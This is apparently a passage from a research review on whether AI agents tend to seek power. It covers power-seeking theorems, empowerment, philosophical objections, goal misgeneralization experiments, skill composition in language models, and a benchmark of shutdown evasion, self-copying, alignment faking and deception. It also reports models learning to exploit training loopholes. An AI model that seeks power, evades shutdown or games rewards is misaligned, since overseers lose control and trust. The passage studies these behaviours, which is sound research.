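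$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts the reward of the current state because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, the original state's power is 2/3, the expected maximum of the two rewards.

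The theorems concern "most" reward functions, in a technical sense of "most". Each reward function has a fixed set of rewards, which can be reassigned among the states in different ways. A claim such as "going right is better than going left" holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments make right better as make left better. For example, suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown is the best outcome in only two of the six possible orders.

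Turner and colleagues proved three main results of this kind:

- A state has at least as much power as another for most reward functions if it offers the same possible futures, after relabelling states, and perhaps more.
- An action that leads to the larger of two such sets of futures is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent can reach those futures only through the two actions.
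- Without discounting, optimal agents tend not to end up in any particular state that they could stay in forever. This includes shutdown, if other such states are available.

The proofs rely on symmetry. If the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, swapping the labels turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. So at least half of the reassignments that favour one set over the other favour the larger set.

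The results apply to agents that act optimally in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues give an example in which moving towards more power is a detour for most reward functions, so the results don't imply that every such move is worthwhile.

The theorems assume optimal agents, but composed agents are often not optimal. In cell 0, the GPI agent ignores a key that an optimal agent would fetch. The theorems also allow any assignment of rewards to states, whereas a short list of features allows only some. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because doing so removes options. But the letter-carrying agent breaks it, because its task weights give it the same reward whether the vase is broken or intact. Reassigning rewards among states would usually make those rewards differ, but changing the weights on letters and mailboxes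 never does.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that changing some parameter can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. For instance, if the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, a rule that picks A for 1 and B for every other number picks B in five of the six settings. A rule that always picks A is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

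With GPI, the task weights can serve as the parameter, but the policy library limits how much they can change the agent's behavior. If the agent has only the rightward policy, it expects no keys and no opened doors from either action in cell 0, so no choice of weights makes it prefer going left. A larger library makes the agent easier to redirect, which brings it closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

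### When an open choice has value for a library

The same idea of power can be applied to a library of policies. For a task with weights w, the best value under any single policy is the largest $\psi^{\pi_i}(s)\cdot w$, where $\psi^{\pi_i}(s)$ is what policy i collects from state s. Averaging over possible tasks gives

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s)\cdot w\right] \;\ge\; \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s)\cdot \mathbb{E}[w]$$

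On the left, the agent learns w before it picks a policy, while on the right it must pick one policy for all tasks. The two sides are equal if one policy is best for every w, and the left side is larger otherwise.

Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and cannot go back. In the first room, one policy collects a unit of coffee and another a unit of food. In the second, every policy collects 0.6 units of each. Coffee's weight c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and food's weight is 1 − c. The first room is worth the larger of c and 1 − c, which averages 0.75. If the agent committed to one policy in advance, it would get only 0.5 on average in that room. The second room is always worth 0.6.

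An agent that has to choose a room before it learns w should therefore enter the first. An agent that already knows w compares the rooms' values for that w instead of their averages. If c = 0.5, the first room is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6, so the agent enters the second and gives up the choice. GPI with fixed weights adds no bonus for keeping other tasks possible.

The agent still enters the first room for 80% of the possible weights, whenever c is below 0.4 or above 0.6. The power theorems describe this kind of tendency, a pattern across tasks that can exist even though the agent places no value on having a choice. The pattern also depends on the amounts. If the second room offered 0.8 units of each, the agent would enter the first for only 40% of the weights.

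Some agents have to act before they know their task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a game in which a person tells the agent its objective only after it has started acting. The agent solves the game by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives. Tasks that change over time can have the same effect if the agent's return includes the later ones. In Barreto and colleagues' foraging world, for example, eating changes which nutrient is desirable. A meta-policy that learns from the whole episode therefore has a reason to stay within reach of both foods, unlike an agent that maximises only the current weighted sum.

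### Deriving value from empowerment

An agent can also treat its range of options as a goal in itself. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose a form of planning without rewards, in which an agent maximises its probability of completing a goal without violating a constraint:

$$\kappa(s) = \max_a \Big\{ p_{\text{done}}(s,a) + p_{\text{continue}}(s,a)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(S')\big] \Big\}$$

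Here $p_{\text{done}}$ is the probability that the agent completes the goal on this step without violating a constraint, and $p_{\text{continue}}$ is the probability that it neither completes the goal nor violates a constraint, and continues from the next state S′. The agent also records where and when each option is likely to succeed or fail. It can then chain these records to predict the result of a sequence of options. In one example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend behind a locked mountain door. It needs a key that a sleeping bear is guarding, and it must drink along the way to stay alive. The planner finds a sequence that succeeds with probability 0.3.

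This explains how the badger pursues a goal but not why it has that goal. For that, Ringstrom and Schrater use empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the agent's next n options and the outcome:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(o_1,\dots,o_n)} I(\text{options};\ \text{outcome} \mid s)$$

If options have no random effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. A key's value is the agent's empowerment with the key minus its empowerment without it. For example, if an agent can achieve one outcome without the key and four with it, the key raises its empowerment from 0 to 2 bits, so the key has a value of 2 bits before the agent uses it for any task.

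Composing subpolicies lets an agent look further ahead. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so an agent that plans with single actions can calculate its empowerment only a few steps ahead. In Ringstrom and Schrater's grid world, looking three actions ahead gave the key a value only near the door, while looking three options ahead gave it a value everywhere on the map. An agent that picks plans by how much they increase its empowerment could therefore set out for a distant key that no task had rewarded.

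The unrewarded subgoal arises here because a designer chose empowerment as the objective. Composing options extends that objective over a longer horizon, but the same options would give the key no value on a task that doesn't require the key. Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the outcomes are worth, so four empty rooms count as much as four rooms with coffee. Turner and colleagues report that their measure gives intuitive answers in some cases where empowerment does not.

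Ringstrom and Schrater demonstrate the theory in small environments with known dynamics. The search over plans can still grow exponentially, and they leave open how to compute plans that react to random events. They also argue that successor representations don't compose with each other. That seems too strong, since Thakoor and colleagues use random switching to chain predictions closely related to successor representations.

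### Objections to the power theorems

Some philosophers doubt that results like these tell us much about what agents with unknown goals would do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires about each possible outcome are random and independent. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, so there is no general bias towards survival or resources.

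An agent with random desires is biased towards options that lead to further choices. Suppose it can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose among four others tomorrow. Today's prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so the agent waits with a probability of 80%. Gallow accepts this bias but denies that it amounts to seeking power or protecting oneself. In one of his examples, an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and surviving a round brings the same choice again. An agent with random desires is likely to play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

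Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to earn it, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, if the agent in cell 0 could take an immediate reward of 0.6 and end the episode, it would not fetch the key, because fetching it is worth only 0.590.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting reassigned rewards because an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearranged versions of them. The count would be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those versions, but training may make most of them very unlikely. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and who is no more likely to commit a crime when someone lists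 more crimes they could commit.

He also describes Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then replace shutdown with Dreamland and avoid the problem. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states alike, then counting states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. For an agent that uses successor features, Dreamland's size matters only if at least one feature distinguishes some parts of it from others. An agent that maximises empowerment could enter because Dreamland has so many distinguishable states.

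Thorstad and Sharadin both respond to arguments that advanced AI would disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that this conclusion requires agents to seek power to a catastrophic degree. That is a much stronger premise than a tendency to keep options open or avoid shutdown, and the theorems don't show it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments first need an account of what it means for something to promote a goal.

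Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He defines one situation as giving an agent more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, plus others. An agent with random goals is then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful situation, because it never has to give anything up. A free key fits this definition, since the agent can always ignore it. A key that takes four extra steps to fetch may not, because the agent can no longer arrive anywhere as early.

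Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first situation, where it is certain to be satisfied. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney concludes that power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-total control over outcomes, and may predict little when every gain in power requires giving something up.

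Thorstad's objection is weaker against a policy library than against an agent with one settled set of values. People do give the same library different task weights, so the alternatives in the count are not just hypothetical. But those weights may not be spread evenly. In the two-room example, 80% of the possible weights lead the agent to the room that leaves it a choice. If its users always value coffee and food about equally, with c between 0.4 and 0.6, it will always enter the other room.

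## Experiments on unrewarded subgoals in trained agents

A direct test of whether recombination creates unrewarded subgoals would compare two agents with the same training experience, only one of which recombines separate subpolicies. Both would face a new task with a step that is useful but has never earned reward. If only the recombining agent took that step, composition would be the likely cause. The closest experiments each lack part of this comparison. In some, agents pursue things that earned no reward, but each agent has a single policy. Others isolate composition carefully, but in language models that solve puzzles, and they measure only whether the final answer is right.

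### Collecting keys that open nothing

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may act competently but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with *Keys and Chests*, a maze game where the agent picks up any key it touches. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens but not for picking up keys.

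Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on screen images of randomly generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This delayed its reward and so lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

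In the training mazes, collecting every key was a good strategy because there was a chest for each one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal with a false one that rewards keys as well as chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing the false goal collects keys somewhat too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours. An agent trained in mazes with few keys therefore learns little about which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent may have learned to pursue keys because collecting them provides a more frequent signal than opening chests.

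This is one of the four routes to an unrewarded subgoal, in which an agent keeps pursuing a subgoal that is no longer useful. Composition cannot be the cause, because the agent has only one policy. But if that policy were added to a library, an agent that composes policies from the library could take the same detours.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on *CoinRun*, a platform game, using levels where a coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They then let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, it ran straight through, although its value estimates were highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right even though the value function favoured the wall. GPI chooses actions using value estimates, so a composed agent may pursue a different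 wrong goal from the one its subpolicies pursue when run alone.

More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

### How earlier goals affect later ones

An agent that trains on several goals in turn may keep pursuing the earlier ones. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies this with 298 trained agents. Each agent had to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence, for three million steps each. In 190 of the training sequences, the mazes also contained an object that had no effect on reward.

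Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted how often it reached each object first. Training had not taught the agents to choose between most of these objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For the 108 agents trained without irrelevant objects, Brown and Young fitted a single score per object, and these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit them.

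Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Agents trained on two goals still favoured features of the first, even if the second goal didn't share them. When both goals had a feature in common, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the agent's weights on its features, and training on a goal changes the weights of that goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed value. As an illustration, suppose that the fixed value is 4, all features are equally easy to learn, and the weights start at 0:

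| Training | Red | Blue | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Blue cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the agent starts training on the blue cross, its weight on crosses already gives that object a value of 2. Training splits the remaining 2 between the weights on "blue" and "cross". Afterwards, a red cross is worth 5 and a blue cross 4, so the agent prefers its old goal to the one it just practised.

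A version of the model that ignored training order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order seems to explain little of the variation. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single type of network.

The weights in this model resemble the task weights in GPI, but they come from the agent's training history and can't simply be replaced. An agent that uses GPI receives new task weights for each task, so its old goals can persist only in its policies and predictions. They might persist there if each new policy starts as a copy of an old one, as the agents with two goals did. Brown and Young did not test this, because each of their agents had a single policy. Their experiment isolates the effects of training history but not of composition. It also concerns final goals that earned reward in training, or objects that resemble them, rather than intermediate steps.

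### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, could pursue useless keys. The model saw a grid as text and had to reach a goal square, choosing one move at a time. Its instructions explained the symbols for keys and doors.

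When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75% figure probably overstates the key's influence, because some non-optimal moves would go towards the key by chance. It is also based on few moves, since 97.2% of all moves were optimal.

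In another test, the model could take either of two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Choosing at random would give about 50%, but the model might have favoured that path even without the key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

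These results suggest that the key attracts the model but don't explain why. Arghal and colleagues did not train the model, so they could not compare versions with different training. The model was presumably trained on many texts in which keys are useful, and the instructions may have made the key seem relevant. Either would be enough to explain the attraction without any recombination of subpolicies. It is also unclear whether the model was ever rewarded for fetching keys in training, so the key may not strictly be an unrewarded subgoal.

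### Composing skills in language models

Researchers have isolated composition more successfully in language models, where a skill is an operation the model can carry out in text. Unlike options, these skills have no starting states or stopping rules of their own, and one network performs them all. The model doesn't compare action values for separate policies, so GPI's guarantee does not apply. A model that has mastered two skills may fail completely when a problem requires both.

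In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that each change a string of characters in a fixed way and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned to apply each function from its name alone. It then trained on further problems without seeing the functions' definitions. In reinforcement learning, it received reward only for a correct final answer.

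The researchers compared three versions of this second stage. One used reinforcement learning on single functions, and another used it on problems that applied one function to the result of another. In the third, the model learned to imitate its own correct solutions to the two-function problems. The test problems combined functions that the model had not practised combining:

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
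|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation, two functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems, which the model had never practised, from 1% to 15%. The ability to combine functions carried over to a number puzzle called Countdown if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic skills. After training on combinations of string functions, it solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty.

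This is good evidence that practice at combining skills was the cause, because the model already knew all the functions and the training conditions differed in whether it practised combining them. Another study, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, reaches a similar conclusion using rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, a model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

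The value of g(x) in f(g(x)) is an intermediate result that earns no reward. The model computes it because the final answer depends on it, much as an agent in Key-to-Door fetches the key because it opens the door. However, the problem states that g is applied first, so the model does not have to discover the step.

In Countdown, the model must combine several given numbers to reach a target, choosing its own intermediate results. With 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a target of 45, it could calculate (2 + 3) × (4 + 5). The intermediate results, 5 and 9, earn no reward but help to reach 45. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the structure of such solutions during reinforcement learning. The model learned to solve problems with more numbers than in training and to use structures it had not seen in training. It mastered balanced structures like (2 +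 3) × (4 + 5) before long chains in which each calculation depends on the previous one.

Park and colleagues provide evidence that a model can reuse calculations as steps in new solutions. But their model trained on Countdown itself, so ordinary reinforcement learning could have taught it to look for useful intermediate numbers. An intermediate number is also useful only within one puzzle. The experiment does not show whether a model would keep seeking a subgoal in other tasks.

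### Knowing the parts but not how to combine them

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a model needs to know separate skills before it can combine them, but that knowing them isn't enough. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about fictional people. A question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. To answer, the model needs one skill to get the editor's name from the accompanying text and another to recall the other facts from training.

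A small model trained on worked answers to such combined questions got 90% right when the chain of relations was familiar, but only 18% when the chain included a relation that wasn't in its training questions. A model that had learned only the separate skills scored 35% and 24%, respectively. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the second model but barely improved the first. When Cheng and colleagues varied which skills the model learned beforehand, only the version that had learned both skills did well on all types of question.

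*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills also teaches a model to combine them. Accuracy on the individual skills often rose above 69%, but in almost all cases the model failed on problems that required both.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined where such failures arise. Their models had to insert or delete items in data structures such as arrays and search trees. They trained one version of each model on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. They rewarded both versions only for the final answer.

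Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences, and gave little or no improvement over the original model when a sequence mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and usually did as well on single operations as training on them directly. The gap between the two kinds of training was largest when the model had to work through separate branches of a problem and then combine the results. He et al. found the same pattern for mixed insertions and deletions in three families of models, and in a small test where the model had to call several software tools.

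They also derived a bound that helps to explain this. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations. For a sequence of T operations,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong final answer}) \le C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here q(c) is how often situation c occurs in training on single operations, and μₜ(c) is how often it occurs at step t of a sequence that has gone correctly so far. If every situation is equally common in both, $C_T$ equals T, so with an error rate of 1% and 20 operations, at most 20% of the answers are wrong. But if some situation is on average five times as common in sequences as in training, $C_T$ is at least 100 and the bound rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. If a situation never occurred in training, the bound does not apply.

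The bound limits how badly a model can do but doesn't prove that it will fail. It identifies a weakness that also affects composed policies: a skill may be reliable only in the situations where it was practised. Thakoor and colleagues similarly found that their walking robot's policies usually combined poorly unless they had trained with frequent switching.

### Why these results disagree

Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning, but other models have not. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of algebra problems, using each answer in the next problem. Although the model could solve the individual problems, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if it had already been trained on examples of two-problem chains. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization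 in Post-Training*, likewise conclude that models learn to combine operations from worked examples, and that reinforcement learning preserves this ability but does not extend it to deeper combinations.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits many of these results. Reinforcement learning can reward a complete solution only if the model sometimes produces one. A model may be able to perform every operation and still never combine them correctly, in which case it gets no reward to learn from.

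Qu tested this with three small language models and two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. The models had different training beforehand but then received the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a single attempt at a new problem succeeded, before and after reinforcement learning:

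| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and 100 mixed sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F, G and 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F, G and 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

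After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly. But before reinforcement learning, none solved any test problem, even with 64 attempts at each, and only Gemma improved afterwards. Gemma could improve because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave it occasional correct solutions to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model also started with some success, at about 5% on three-function problems.

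The results support Cheng and colleagues' view that the separate skills matter, because 100 mixed sequences helped only the models that had also learned G separately. But learning G separately was not necessary with more mixed data, since models trained on F and 300 mixed sequences improved even though they still almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate skills may not improve predictions if we already know how often a model produces complete solutions.

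As in ordinary reinforcement learning, Qu's models learned to combine operations only after chance or worked examples had led them to a complete solution. An agent that combines policies with GPI doesn't need a rewarded attempt at a new task first.

### Instrumental behaviour over the course of training

Puzzles of this kind give a model little opportunity to seek resources or avoid shutdown. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, tests for such behaviour directly. Its 76 items fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. In one item, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The model has to describe what it would do, including any steps that people might not immediately notice.

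Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, through its training. The model first learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, for example for correct mathematics or working code. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour. The table shows six of the 16 versions they tested:

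| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning, since the rate was already 38.2% rather than 25.0% when it began. The peak at step 200 is only six items higher. The neighbouring versions, at steps 175 and 275, had rates of 34.2% and 38.2%, so the peak may be largely noise.

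The later decline is more convincing because it continued over several versions. Between the first version in the table and the final model, 13 items changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end of training.

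However, this evidence depends heavily on GPT-4o's judgement. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same responses, and the two judges agreed on 68.75% on average. At step 200 they agreed on 55.3%, little more than expected from unrelated judgements. Agreement was highest for the final model, at 88.2%, which Alparslan and colleagues take as a sign that its responses are easier to classify.

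The reported figures suggest instead that Gemini judged almost nothing to be instrumental. For the first version in the table, GPT-4o flagged 25.0% of responses and the judges disagreed on 25.0%. For the final model, both figures were 11.8%. The average difference between the judges' scores also equalled GPT-4o's average score in both cases, at 0.303 and 0.224. The same figures would result if Gemini had scored every response zero. Agreement would then have risen only because GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, and Gemini's judgements would not independently confirm the decline.

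The benchmark also measures only what a model writes about imaginary situations, not whether it would act that way with real tools or has a lasting goal. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). If later versions reasoned at greater length, more of their responses may have reached the limit before describing a plan, which could explain part of the decline.

Other experiments found that reinforcement learning made models behave worse. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray its partner and then became more selfish in unrelated tests, such as deciding how to divide money. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit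 loopholes in their training tasks when this raised their reward.

These findings are compatible with a decline in OLMo-3, because the models were rewarded for different things. Betrayal directly increased the reward in Jiao and colleagues' game, whereas gaining resources or avoiding shutdown rarely helps with a mathematics problem. The power-seeking theorems concern optimal or easily redirected agents in environments where keeping options open is useful, so they do not imply that every kind of reinforcement learning will increase such behaviour. Jiao and colleagues also measured selfishness, which differs from pursuing intermediate goals.

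None of these three studies varied whether the models practised combining skills, so none can show that composition changed their behaviour. He and colleagues trained one version of their models on single operations and another on sequences of the same operations. Testing both for instrumental behaviour would better show whether practice at combining skills makes a difference, although data-structure exercises may be too narrow to reveal one.
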